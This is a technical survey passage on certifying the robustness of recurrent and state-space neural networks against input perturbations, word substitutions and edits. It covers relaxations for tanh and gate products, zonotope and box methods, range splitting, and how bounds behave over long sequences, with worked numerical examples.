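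All-frame certification was faster than one-frame certification. On the 14-frame network with 64 hidden units, it took 34 seconds, while one-frame certification took more than 14 minutes. This is at least partly because all-frame certification searches for the radius once, while the one-frame protocol searches 14 times. So there is little computational reason to report only the one-frame radius.

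### Replacing words with synonyms

An attacker changing text has to use actual words, so certificates against word substitution replace the norm ball with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. A 22-word review with five substitutes per word has $6^{22}$ versions, about $1.3\times10^{17}$, far too many to test one by one.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) turns each list into a box. Along every coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value in any permitted word's embedding to the largest. Interval bound propagation then carries the boxes through the network, which may be an LSTM, and a successful certificate covers all $6^{22}$ versions in one calculation. The drawback is that each box also contains many points that are not words.

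In an invented two-dimensional embedding, "good" is (0.9, 0.2), "fine" is (0.5, 0.6) and "great" is (1.0, −0.1). The box for these words is [0.5, 1.0] × [−0.1, 0.6]. If the embedding contributes the sum of its coordinates to the lead, "good" and "fine" both contribute 1.1 and "great" contributes 0.9. Replacing "good" with the worst word, "great", therefore lowers the lead by 0.2. But the worst point in the box is (0.5, −0.1), which contributes 0.4, so the interval calculation has to allow for a loss of 0.7.

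Linear bounds can avoid this particular loss. For a word with embedding $x_t$ and permitted embeddings $w\in W_t$, including $x_t$ itself, the largest loss is

$$L_t=\max_{w\in W_t}\ a_t\cdot(x_t-w),$$

which a program finds by trying each word on the list once. The frame budgets then carry over with $L_t$ in place of $\varepsilon n_t$. For an attacker who may replace up to $k$ words, one adds the $k$ largest losses. The earlier condition applies here too: the coefficients $a_t$ must come from relaxations that hold for all the permitted substitutions.

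Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers on long sequences in which an attacker may replace each word with any synonym from a list. Checking the combinations individually would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Such a certificate covers only the substitutes on the list, and it requires the prediction to stay the same for all of them, even one that changes the meaning of the sentence. Jia and colleagues also trained networks with these boxes, and certified training has since become the main way to get networks certified against word substitutions.

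### Inserting and deleting words

Insertions and deletions are harder because they move every later word to a different time step, so boxes around the original embeddings at each step don't usefully describe the result. Convolutional and recurrent networks can read sequences of any length, but the usual verifier unrolls a fixed number of steps.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) handle this in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* with a method called ARC. The user defines string transformations, each of which matches a piece of the text and specifies what may replace it, and limits how many times the attacker may apply each one. A transformation can, for example, delete a stop word such as "the", duplicate a word or swap in a synonym.

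ARC takes advantage of the fact that many edited sentences begin the same way. For deletions alone, let $B_{i,j}$ be a box containing every hidden state that the network can reach after the first $i$ original words with exactly $j$ deletions. The last of these words was either kept or deleted, so

$$B_{i,j}=\text{box}\big(F(B_{i-1,j},\,x_i)\ \cup\ B_{i-1,j-1}\big),$$

where $F$ applies one step of the network to a whole box of states, and impossible combinations contribute nothing. A duplicated word would add a term in which $F$ reads $x_i$ twice, and a synonym would add one in which it reads a substitute. The verifier stores each box and reuses it. The number of boxes grows with the length of the text times the number of permitted edits, while the number of edited sentences grows much faster.

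A network with one hidden unit illustrates the calculation. Let $h_t=\tanh(h_{t-1}+x_t)$, let the input be 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, and allow at most one deletion. With no deletions, the states are 0.462, 0.256 and 0.576. With one deletion, the state after the first word is 0, because the network has read nothing. After two words it is either −0.197 (first word deleted) or 0.462 (second word deleted), which gives the box [−0.197, 0.462]. Reading the third word takes this box to [0.200, 0.697], and deleting the third word gives 0.256, which is already inside. The final state therefore lies in [0.200, 0.697] whichever word the attacker deletes. This range is exact. With many hidden units, enclosing several possible states in one box adds combinations that no edited sentence can produce, which also loosens the bounds at later steps.

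Edit distance allows the attacker to do more, because it doesn't restrict replacements to an approved list. It is the smallest number of single-word or single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 22-word sentence has about 450,000 neighbours at distance one, and most of them involve a word unrelated to the original. A box containing every possible insertion would have to span the entire vocabulary, and after a single step of interval arithmetic the bounds on the state would usually be too loose to be useful.

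In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) instead bound how much one edit can change the output of a convolutional text classifier, and train the network to keep that amount small. If an edit can reduce the lead by at most 1 and the clean lead is 2.5, no two edits can change the prediction. One ordinary run of the network then gives the certificate, without a search through edited strings. Other edit-distance certificates use randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text and can be applied to a recurrent network without bounding its cell.

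## Bounding a new recurrent cell

All of these certificates except those from randomised smoothing need bounds on the recurrent cell. A new cell rarely needs a new theory, because most cells combine the same few operations. Most of the work is in bounding each operation tightly.

### A procedure for any cell

The starting point is a list of the cell's operations in the order in which the network carries them out. For each one, the verifier takes the ranges of its inputs from the bounds already computed and then applies the rule for that type of operation:

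1. Affine operations (matrix multiplications, additions and constant offsets) pass through a zonotope or a linear bound exactly.
2. A function of one number, such as tanh or sigmoid, gets two lines, one below the curve and one above it over the whole input range.
3. A product of two varying numbers gets two planes. If a factor comes from an activation function, it is better to enclose the activation and the product together.

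The bounds on the new state then become inputs to the next time step. Each enclosure contains every value its operation can produce, so the final bounds are valid even if the enclosures are loose. But one wrong enclosure invalidates every certificate that depends on it, and often makes the reported radii larger.

For each hidden unit and time step, a vanilla cell has one tanh and an LSTM has three products: $\sigma(f)\,c$, $\sigma(i)\tanh(g)$ and $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$, where $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ are pre-activations. Ko and colleagues bound all three products with two types of plane, one for a sigmoid times an ordinary number and one for a sigmoid times a tanh.

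A program that bounds LSTMs already contains every relaxation a GRU requires. Zhang and colleagues write the GRU update as $h'=(1-z)\odot n+z\odot h$, so $z$ weights the old state $h$, the reverse of the convention in the GRU equations given earlier. If $z=\sigma(a)$ and $n=\tanh(b)$, then $1-\sigma(a)=\sigma(-a)$ and the update becomes $\sigma(-a)\tanh(b)+\sigma(a)\,h$. The reset gate adds one more product of a sigmoid and an ordinary number.

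The placement of the reset gate can affect the certified radius. If the gate multiplies the old state directly, the entries of that state stay between −1 and 1, provided the network starts from zero. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the gate multiplies $W_hh+b_h$, whose entries can be much larger. A product is harder to bound tightly when its factors have wider ranges.

### Two parallel lines for tanh

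Suppose the input $x$ of a tanh lies between $l$ and $u$. Du and colleagues give both lines the slope of the straight line through the ends of the curve,

$$k=\frac{\tanh u-\tanh l}{u-l}.$$

What remains is to find how far the curve strays from a line of this slope. Let $D(x)=\tanh x-kx$, which has the same value at both ends. Its derivative, $1-\tanh^2x-k$, is zero at $x=\pm\tau$, where $\tau=\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-k}$. $D$ falls until −τ, rises until τ and then falls again. Its smallest and largest values on the range are therefore at

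$$x_-=\max(l,-\tau),\qquad x_+=\min(u,\tau),$$

and the enclosure is

$$kx+D(x_-)\ \le\ \tanh x\ \le\ kx+D(x_+).$$

On the range [−4, 0] from the two-unit network, τ is 1.317, and the formula gives the same lines as before, with an error of 0.2685 either way. The sigmoid needs no separate derivation because $\sigma(x)=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(x/2)\big)$.

DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method for feed-forward networks, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. On [−4, 0] that slope is 0.0013, and the error is ±0.497, nearly twice Cert-RNN's. However, DeepZ gives the exact output range, [−0.999, 0], while Cert-RNN's range extends down to −1.536. Du and colleagues chose to minimise the new error term but acknowledge that minimising the output range might sometimes give better certificates.

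### Planes for a sigmoid times a tanh

For a plain product $xy$, let $x_c$ and $y_c$ be the midpoints of the two ranges and $w_x$ and $w_y$ their widths. Then

$$xy=y_c\,x+x_c\,y-x_cy_c+(x-x_c)(y-y_c).$$

The first three terms form a plane, and the last is at most $w_xw_y/4$ in absolute value. Shifting the plane up and down by that amount therefore bounds the product between two parallel planes a vertical distance $w_xw_y/2$ apart. No parallel pair can be closer. For any plane, the sum of the product's heights above it at two opposite corners of the rectangle differs from the sum at the other two by $w_xw_y$. This difference is at most twice the vertical distance between the bounding planes, so that distance must be at least $w_xw_y/2$.

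Du and colleagues first tried enclosing the sigmoid and the tanh separately and then using this rule to multiply the enclosures. Each of the three steps adds an error term. Their final method treats $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ as a single surface and adds only one error term.

A numerical example shows the difference. Let the output gate's pre-activation $x$ lie between 0.4 and 1.6, and the memory $y$ between 0.23 and 0.82. Separate enclosures give a total error of about 0.045 either way. For ranges in which both variables are positive, the joint planes have slopes

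$$A=\frac{(\sigma(u_x)-\sigma(l_x))(\tanh u_y+\tanh l_y)}{2w_x},\qquad B=\frac{(\sigma(u_x)+\sigma(l_x))(\tanh u_y-\tanh l_y)}{2w_y}.$$

Here $A=0.088$ and $B=0.544$. The lower plane has offset −0.077 and meets the surface at two opposite corners. The upper plane has offset −0.018 and touches the surface from above. The error is 0.030 in either direction, a third less than before.

The full method has nine cases, because each of the two ranges may lie above zero, below zero or across it. Several follow from others by symmetry. The paper's recipe for the upper plane can fail when both variables are positive. The surface is saddle-shaped near $y=0$, but the paper describes it as concave and takes the point where a plane of the chosen slope is tangent to it. This example has two such points, near (0.55, 0.40) and (1.46, 0.65). The tangent plane at the first lies about 0.007 below the surface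 at the second, so it is not an upper bound. A safe implementation compares every tangent point, the edges and the corners.

Ko and colleagues avoid a case analysis by using gradient descent to solve a constrained optimisation problem for each plane. The upper and lower planes need not be parallel, so they can fit the surface more closely. However, the method requires many searches, because every product in every hidden unit needs its own planes at every time step.

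PROVER, by Ryou and colleagues, also optimises the planes but replaces most of the search with a small linear program. It samples 100 points from the rectangle and, among the planes that stay below the surface at all of them, finds the one with the smallest total gap. The plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, so PROVER finds the exact minimum of the surface minus the plane and shifts the plane by that amount.

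This minimum must lie at a corner, at a stationary point on an edge or at a stationary point inside the rectangle. Let $s=\sigma(x)$, and let $A$ and $B$ now be the slopes of the sampled plane. An interior stationary point then has to satisfy

$$s(1-s)^2(s-B)=A^2,$$

a quartic equation with at most four solutions. For $\sigma(x)\,y$ the interior has no minimum or maximum at all. The check therefore takes a fixed, small amount of work, and it would find both tangent points in the example above.

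The best plane for one product isn't always the best for the whole network. PROVER therefore solves the linear program five times, once with samples from the whole rectangle and once for each of the four triangles formed by its diagonals. It then takes a weighted average of the five planes and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the final lead. A weighted average of lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the search can stop at any time without invalidating a certificate.

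The ranges in the numerical example come from Ryou and colleagues' own illustration, with one correction. The paper prints the memory's range as [−0.79, 0.62], which does not fit the cell's equations, while the planes it prints fit a range of about [0.23, 0.82]. The five linear programs produce only two different lower planes:

$$0.04x+0.46y+0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.13x+0.63y-0.17.$$

Each of the two planes passes through three corners of the surface, up to rounding. Cert-RNN's lower plane is exactly halfway between them. PROVER weights them 0.31 and 0.69 because that mixture helps this certificate most. These weights and similar changes at the other units together make the guaranteed lead positive.

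*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) jointly chooses the two planes that bound a gate product to minimise both the volume and the surface area of the region between them.

### Radii and running times

Cert-RNN's average radius for the two-frame vanilla network is almost twice POPQORN's. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to tracking how variables depend on one another, which they say POPQORN's interval arithmetic cannot do. That explanation is doubtful, because POPQORN carries its linear bounds back to the input and so also tracks shared dependence. POPQORN was faster on this network, taking 0.13 minutes to Cert-RNN's 0.61, because its implementation was parallel.

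The LSTM results isolate the effect of the joint planes. In the table, the number after "LSTM" is the number of frames, and running times in minutes are in brackets. All networks have 32 hidden units.

| Network | POPQORN | Cert-RNN, separate enclosures | Cert-RNN, joint planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-1-32 | 0.0152 (46.78) | 0.0132 (0.90) | 0.0187 (2.66) |
| LSTM-2-32 | 0.0147 (150.00) | 0.0132 (2.47) | 0.0176 (8.42) |
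| LSTM-4-32 | 0.0093 (551.70) | 0.0071 (7.61) | 0.0095 (29.24) |
| LSTM-7-32 | 0.0054 (1,522.77) | 0.0031 (20.82) | 0.0056 (90.99) |

On all nine LSTMs in the paper, including the five not shown here, Cert-RNN's radii are larger than POPQORN's with joint planes but smaller with separate enclosures. Zonotopes alone therefore don't explain Cert-RNN's advantage on LSTMs. The advantage in radius shrinks from 23% with one frame to about 4% with seven. With seven frames, the main benefit is that certification takes an hour and a half instead of 25 hours.

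Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten digit images, each cut into seven frames. To certify changes to the first frame, the hardest case, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with a single plane per bound and 348 seconds with the weighted planes, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN at every frame. Neither paper compares PROVER with Cert-RNN, and the networks and protocols differ too much to rank the two methods from these figures.

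The weighted planes help most when a network has several stacked LSTM layers. With four frames and changes of up to 0.01 to every pixel, the single-plane version certified 89% of the test images for one layer, 73% for two and 65% for three. The weighted version certified 91%, 92% and 95%. At ε = 0.013, the weighted planes raised the two-layer result from 39% to 89%. Each percentage is out of 100 test images that the network classified correctly.

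### Speech and motion data

PROVER's speech tests apply the same procedure to every step between the recorded sound and the prediction. Speech classifiers usually convert the sound into its energy in several frequency bands. PROVER breaks this conversion into two matrix multiplications, a squaring and a logarithm. The matrix multiplications need no approximation, but the squaring and the logarithm each need a line that bounds them from below and another from above. The lower line for the squaring should also stay above zero where possible, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers.

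The first classifier recognises spoken digits with two LSTM layers of 32 units, and its accuracy without an attack is 83.6%. The attacker may change every sample of the recording, with the size of the change measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample. The single-plane version certified 86% of the correctly classified recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. Replacing the lines in the sound conversion with plain intervals reduced these figures to 61% and 20%. At −70 dB, the weighted planes certified twice as many recordings as single planes.

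On a harder dataset with 35 spoken words, the weighted planes gave 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 80%. Each certificate requires 34 comparisons between the correct word and a rival, which also makes the calculation slower.

All of these changes are extremely quiet. At −90 dB, no sample moves by more than about 1/32,000 of the loudest one, which is roughly the smallest step a 16-bit recording can store if it uses its full range. A level of −110 dB is a tenth of that. The results show that certification can cover a complete speech classifier, but they don't cover audible background noise.

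PROVER also certified a network that classifies human movement from phone sensor data, using four LSTM layers of 256 units each. Certification was faster than in the speech tests, even though the network is much larger, because six classes require only five comparisons.

### Intersecting a zonotope with a box

The lines Cert-RNN uses to bound tanh can allow outputs that tanh cannot produce. A box gives the exact range of a tanh but loses the dependence between variables. Zhang and colleagues combine both shapes in InterZono, the intersection of a main zonotope, which tracks the dependence, and a supporting box, which limits the range of each variable.

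An affine layer transforms the zonotope and the box separately. Before a nonlinear function, the verifier computes two ranges for each number, one from each shape, and takes the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. It uses the resulting range to draw new lines for the zonotope and calculate a new box.

In the two-unit network, the zonotope bounds the first tanh's output to [−1.536, 0], and the box bounds it to [−0.999, 0]. If this output were the input to another tanh, lines drawn for the zonotope's range would have an error of ±0.095, and lines drawn for the intersection of the two ranges would have an error of ±0.041. Intersecting the ranges helps at the next nonlinear step, so the benefit doesn't appear in a network that ends after the first.

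For a gate product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, the supporting box is also exact. The product increases with $y$, so its minimum is at $y = l_y$ and its maximum is at $y = u_y$. Comparing the product at the two ends of the range of $x$ then gives each extreme value.

The paper's formula for the box after a tanh misprints $\tanh l$ and $\tanh u$ as $l$ and $u$. As printed, the formula would turn an input range of [1, 5] into an output range of [1, 5], which contains no value of tanh. The formula for gate products applies the functions correctly.

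Zhang and colleagues tested both shapes on networks that classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and Yelp business reviews, with the attacker changing every word's embedding. The percentages are certified accuracies. Their table doesn't list ε, so the figures are useful only for comparing the two shapes.

| Network | Rotten Tomatoes, zonotope | Rotten Tomatoes, InterZono | Yelp, zonotope | Yelp, InterZono |
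|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-32 | 6.80% | 14.81% | 15.67% | 27.37% |
| LSTM-64 | 5.79% | 10.58% | 14.32% | 22.60% |
| GRU-32 | 17.38% | 17.83% | 21.69% | 22.07% |
| GRU-64 | 17.14% | 18.18% | 28.81% | 29.44% |

On Rotten Tomatoes the running times are nearly identical, at about 74 seconds for the whole test set of some 4,800 reviews. On Yelp, InterZono takes roughly 10% to 20% longer. Cert-RNN took about 41 hours on its film-review LSTM for far fewer reviews, but it searched word by word with 12 trials per word, so a 22-word review required 264 passes through the network instead of one.

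The four Yelp networks have the same ordinary accuracies, to two decimal places, as networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with their own certified bounds. The comparison therefore probably uses networks already adapted to InterZono, and the gain could differ on ordinarily trained networks.

### One GRU update

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain on GRUs to their having fewer variables and nonlinear functions than LSTMs. The form of the GRU update may be another reason. Consider one unit,

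$$h'=(1-z)\,n+z\,h,\qquad z\in[0.4,0.6],\quad n\in[0.5,0.7],\quad h\in[0.4,0.6].$$

Applying interval arithmetic to each term separately gives $(1-z)n$ in [0.20, 0.42] and $zh$ in [0.16, 0.36], so their sum is in [0.36, 0.78]. This range combines incompatible values of $z$, since its upper end requires $z=0.4$ in the first term and $z=0.6$ in the second.

The exact range is easy to find. With any two of the variables fixed, $h'$ is a linear function of the third, so its extremes lie at corners of the box of permitted values. The minimum is at $z=0.6$, $n=0.5$, $h=0.4$ and the maximum at $z=0.4$, $n=0.7$, $h=0.6$:

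$$0.4(0.5)+0.6(0.4)=0.44,\qquad 0.6(0.7)+0.4(0.6)=0.66.$$

The width is 0.22, compared with 0.42 for the term-by-term calculation. Because both weights are positive, the lowest $n$ and $h$ give the minimum and the highest give the maximum. The verifier therefore only has to try the two extreme values of $z$ for each bound. The update is a weighted average, so the bounds on the new state also stay between the lowest and highest values of $n$ and $h$.

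Rearranging a formula helps interval arithmetic only if it removes more repetition than it creates. Rewriting the update as $n+z(h-n)$ removes the repeated $z$ but repeats $n$, and plain intervals then give [0.32, 0.76], which is even wider.

A zonotope removes most of the excess without a special rule. Write $n=0.6+0.1e_1$, $h=0.5+0.1e_2$ and $z=0.5+0.1e_3$. The product rule turns the two terms into

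$$\begin{aligned}(1-z)n&=0.30+0.05e_1-0.06e_3+0.01e_4,\\ zh&=0.25+0.05e_2+0.05e_3+0.01e_5,\end{aligned}$$

where $e_4$ and $e_5$ cover the errors of the two products. In the sum, the contributions of $z$ almost cancel, leaving −0.01$e_3$. The resulting range is [0.42, 0.68]. Intersecting it with the exact box restores [0.44, 0.66], but there was little left to remove. An LSTM has no such pair of complementary weights. Its forget and input gates are separate, so nothing forces one to fall when the other rises.

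This calculation treats the three variables as independent. In a real GRU, $z$ and $n$ both depend on the old state, so the true range may be narrower than the one the corner rule gives. The zonotope can represent some of that dependence, which is a reason to carry the zonotope forward even when the box gives a tighter range at one step.

### Splitting a range when the first bound fails

If a bound is too loose, a verifier can also split a range in two, because shorter ranges allow tighter lines. For tanh, splitting [−2, 2] at 0 reduces the error of the parallel lines from about ±0.28 to about ±0.14 on each half.

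Every further split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong (June 2026) choose which splits to make using SHAP, a method for estimating how much each part of a calculation contributes to a prediction. They rank the hidden units at each time step by their influence on the predicted label's score. They keep only units whose pre-activation range crosses zero, select the top five, and split the earliest first, because a tighter bound at an early step improves all the later ones.

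Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU, since the function is exactly linear on either side. For tanh and sigmoid, the best point depends on the range, so in their LSTM tests Lin and Hong choose the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines.

Splitting helped most on short sequences. For a tanh network with 16 units, on CIFAR-10 images cut into eight frames, splitting certified 35 of the 50 inputs on which the basic bound had failed. With 32 frames, it certified 16 of 50. The best LSTM result was 38 of 49, with two frames and eight units, compared with 8 of 50 for seven frames and 32 units. A limited number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error as the sequence grows.

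These counts don't measure how much the certified radius grew. Lin and Hong raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the basic bound failed, then tested whether splitting could certify the input at that ε. A success may therefore mean a gain of only 0.001. The first 50 images from each dataset include any that the network misclassified, so some certificates may guarantee that a wrong label stays the same.

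Splitting can also tighten the bounds on gate products. In the GRU example, splitting the range of $z$ at 0.5 halves the error of both products. The zonotope then gives [0.44, 0.67] for one half and [0.43, 0.66] for the other, so the combined bound is [0.43, 0.67]. This removes half of the excess that remained before the split.

In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a method that can split the inputs of any nonlinear operation, including the multiplications in an LSTM. It uses the existing linear bounds to estimate which split would help most and looks up good splitting points in a precomputed table. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, so a user can apply it to a new cell by describing the cell's operations, without deriving a new splitting rule.

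### Attention, two directions and generated sequences

An attention layer gives each hidden state a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the states. The function that produces the weights is the softmax. If the score of state $t$ lies between $l_t$ and $u_t$, its largest possible weight is

$$\frac{e^{u_t}}{e^{u_t}+\sum_{s\ne t}e^{l_s}},$$

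because the weight rises with its own score and falls with all the others. Exchanging $l$ and $u$ gives the smallest possible weight.

With two states, the weighted average has the same form as the GRU update, and the corner rule gives its exact range when the weight and the states vary independently. With more states, the average is largest when every state first gets its minimum weight and the remaining weight goes to the state with the highest upper bound, up to that state's maximum weight, then to the next highest, and so on. Bounding each weighted state separately would ignore the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

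Bonaert and colleagues' zonotope rules for transformers cover the same operations and also track dependence, so the components for certifying a recurrent network with attention exist. There is no evidence yet of how well they work together, because Cert-RNN, PROVER, RNN-Guard and Lin and Hong's method were all tested on recurrent networks without attention.

A bidirectional network runs one recurrent network forward through the sequence and another backward, then combines their states. It needs no new relaxation. But a change to one frame affects both directions, so a linear bound must add the two sets of coefficients for that frame before taking the dual norm. Taking the norms separately would let the attacker change the frame differently in each direction. The published tests of these four methods use only unidirectional networks, so they don't show what radii to expect for bidirectional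 ones.

Sequence-to-sequence models, such as translation systems, are harder to certify. An encoder reads the input, and a decoder produces the output one word at a time, feeding each chosen word back in to produce the next. If the decoder always picks the word with the highest score, the verifier can certify the whole output word by word. It proves that the first word cannot change, which fixes the decoder's next input, and then does the same for each later word, up to the end-of-sentence marker. Because the words fed back are fixed, the attacker's change can affect later words only through the hidden state.

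This reduces the problem to a series of classification certificates, but each one may have to rule out tens of thousands of rival words. The certificates also prove only that the output stays identical, so a translation that replaces one word with a suitable synonym would fail. Certifying the top word at each step would not be enough for the many systems that use beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares their total scores. Lin and Hong still list encoder-decoder models as future work.

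## Keeping the bounds useful over long sequences

Tight bounds on a single step are not enough when a network repeats that step hundreds of times. Cert-RNN's digit networks read at most 14 frames, but a film review can run to 500 words. At that length, whether certification succeeds depends largely on how the error in the bounds at one step affects the bounds at the next.

Xie and Alanwar separate two sources of error. Within a step, the box for an update can be larger than the set of states the update can produce, for example because the verifier treats two related quantities as independent. Across steps, enclosing the state can add error at the next step, even if every enclosure is as small as possible. Error across steps compounds, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Xie and Alanwar call a shape exact in time if it adds no error across steps. With such a shape,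 enclosing the state as tightly as possible at every step gives the same result as enclosing the true set of final states once.

### The wrapping effect

A linear network with two state variables shows how badly a box can do:

$$h_t=U h_{t-1}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}x_t,\qquad U=0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad |x_t|\le\varepsilon,\quad h_0=0.$$

The matrix $U$ rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by $0.6\sqrt2\approx0.849$. Each input adds a vector of length at most $0.707\varepsilon$. Summing the geometric series shows that the state never gets longer than $0.707\varepsilon/(1-0.849)$, or about $4.67\varepsilon$, however many inputs arrive.

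Interval arithmetic uses the absolute values of the entries of $U$, so the minus sign disappears. Both coordinates then have the same radius,

$$r_t=1.2\,r_{t-1}+0.5\varepsilon,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r_t=2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t-1).$$

The box's radius is about $13\varepsilon$ after 10 steps and $22{,}700\varepsilon$ after 50. Without new inputs, the true state would shrink by 15% per step, but its box would still grow by 20%.

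The error first appears at the second step. After one input, both coordinates equal $0.5x_1$, so the second row of $U$, which subtracts one from the other, gives zero. The box has only a separate range of $\pm0.5\varepsilon$ for each coordinate, so it allows the difference, multiplied by 0.6, to be as large as $0.6\varepsilon$. The exact radii at step two are $1.1\varepsilon$ and $0.5\varepsilon$, but the box gives $1.1\varepsilon$ for both.

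An upright square drawn around a rotated square has to be larger than it, and the next step rotates that larger square. This is the wrapping effect, which interval analysts have known about since the 1960s.

A disk avoids the problem because rotating it does not change its shape. In the example, the disk's radius follows $\rho_t=0.849\rho_{t-1}+0.707\varepsilon$ and never exceeds $4.67\varepsilon$. A zonotope is even tighter because linear steps add no approximation error, and in this example it is exact.

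However, a zonotope needs a new error term for every input and every nonlinear operation. After a few hundred steps, the verifier has to limit the number of error terms by replacing some of them with a box. This limit is called the budget. With a budget of zero, the zonotope is a box and diverges in the same way.

### Which shape suits which recurrence

State-space models are sequence models whose state update is linear in the previous state. In many of them, each state variable, or channel, has its own update,

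$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+u_t,$$

where the decay $a_t$ sets how much of the old state remains and $u_t$ is the new contribution.

Three of the architectures that Xie and Alanwar study have decays between 0 and 1. Mamba computes its decays from the input, S4D with real decays keeps them fixed, and minGRU is a simplified GRU whose gate depends on the input but not the state. The update does not mix channels, so it involves no rotation. If the verifier has an interval for each $a_t$ and $u_t$, the reachable values of a channel also form an interval, and combinations of endpoint values give its exact ends, so boxes add no error over time.

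This result starts from given intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$, which may already be loose. In minGRU, $a_t=1-z_t$ and $u_t=z_tg_t$ share the gate $z_t$, but the box lets them vary independently, as in the earlier GRU example. The recurrence does not amplify this looseness beyond what the intervals already allow, although the looseness can spread through deeper layers.

S4D also has a version with complex decays, which act on pairs of real numbers. A decay of size $|\lambda|$ and angle θ shrinks the pair and rotates it. The corresponding box grows or shrinks by the factor

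$$|\lambda|\,(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|)$$

at each step. With $|\lambda|=0.8$ and an angle of 45 degrees, the true state shrinks by 20% per step and the box grows by 13%.

Disks follow this update without compounding error. They contain some unreachable states, because each real input moves the state along a line segment and the disk has to surround that segment. Xie and Alanwar prove that the disk's radius is at most $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state, at any sequence length. The final certificate can be looser by more than this factor, because the output may depend on a direction in which the true states hardly vary. The proof requires fixed decays. If the angle depends on the input, no constant factor works for every network.

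In LSTMs and GRUs, the gates read the old state, and the recurrent matrices mix hidden units with both positive and negative weights. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units that uses the rotating matrix $U$ inside its tanh. Its true states differ by less than $9.4\varepsilon$. The tanh stops the box from growing without limit, but for every positive $\varepsilon$ the box still approaches a width of at least 0.94, almost half the range from −1 to 1.

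A smaller perturbation only delays this failure, by about 25 time steps for each hundredfold reduction in ε. The box reaches half its limiting width after 14 steps for ε = 0.01, 39 steps for ε = 0.0001, and 90 steps for ε = 10⁻⁸.

The gates in this LSTM are constant, so the failure comes entirely from the recurrent matrix. A linear state-space model with the same matrix has the same problem, as the first example showed. Whether the bounds fail depends on how well the bounding shape matches the update, not on whether the network is a state-space model or an RNN.

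### How far the bounds reach in trained networks

Xie and Alanwar tested these explanations on two-layer networks of width 64 that classify IMDB film reviews. They used standard training and set their own predictions and pass criteria before the main experiments.

The distance probe measures how the bound worsens as a change to the input passes through more steps. A network reads 1,024 neutral words followed by a review, and the attacker changes one word's embedding, with the size of the change measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The probe then moves the changed word further from the end.

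On LSTMs and GRUs, the radius that boxes could certify shrank quickly as the changed word moved further from the end of the sequence. At 16 steps from the end, the median certified radius was at most 0.00012 times its value for a change to the last word. At 128 steps or more, boxes certified nothing.

A zonotope with a budget of 2,048 error terms did much better. On most documents, it kept at least a tenth of its last-word radius up to 128 steps for GRUs and 512 for LSTMs. At 1,024 steps it still certified a positive radius on every document, but no GRU document kept a tenth of its last-word radius, and only 14% to 58.5% of LSTM documents did, depending on the training run. Xie and Alanwar had predicted 80%. In a separate test on one training run, larger budgets extended this range up to 1,024 steps, the longest distance tested.

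CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, also worked over longer sequences than boxes did. At 64 steps it kept a tenth of its last-word radius on all 20 documents tested for each gated network. Each bound took 160 to 181 seconds on four processor threads. A cheaper version, CROWN-IBP, uses boxes for the intermediate ranges and linear bounds only for the final calculation. Like plain boxes, it certified nothing at 64 steps, so the intermediate ranges need linear bounds too.

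Xie and Alanwar also took measurements to explain why the boxes failed. On the median document, small differences between two true states shrank over time. In the corresponding interval calculation, widths grew by a factor of about 1.17 to 2.32 per word (0.16 to 0.84 in natural logarithm). At the lower rate, a width would grow by a factor of almost 3,000 over 50 words if the gates and tanh functions didn't cap it first.

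For Mamba and S4D with real decays, by contrast, certified radii grew as the changed word moved away from the end, because distant words have less influence. From the last word to 1,024 steps back, the median increase was a factor of 9.7 to 18 for Mamba and 24 to 58 for S4D.

Zonotopes could still improve the bounds within each step. On one Mamba network, a budget of 256 made the median certified radius 110 times as large as the box's for the last word and 30 times as large at 512 steps. On an S4D network, it was only 10 and 1.1 times as large. At 512 steps, each zonotope bound took as much computation as 34 to 110 box calculations. At that length, the zonotope's radius was also less than 99% of the box's on about half or more of the S4D documents, contrary to the prediction.

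### Longer contexts and looser boxes

The context-length probe changes every word's embedding slightly and places up to 4,096 neutral words before the review. It compares the loss of margin allowed by the box with the loss predicted by the network's gradients. A ratio of 1,000 means the box allows a loss 1,000 times larger than a very small perturbation would cause.

For all ten networks with real decays between 0 and 1, increasing the context from 256 to 4,096 words multiplied the median ratio by 0.69 to 1.06. As predicted, error did not build up over time. But the ratios ranged from 508 to 178,000, so boxes that are exact in time can still be far too loose for a practical perturbation. None of the ordinarily trained networks received a certificate under synonym substitution.

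For S4D with complex decays, the same calculation gave a ratio of about $4.8\times10^{65}$ without any added context. With at least 1,024 added words, the bounds on almost every document exceeded the largest number the program could represent. With the same weights and documents, disks kept the ratio between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. This is the clearest evidence that the shape caused the failure, although Xie and Alanwar trained only two networks of this type.

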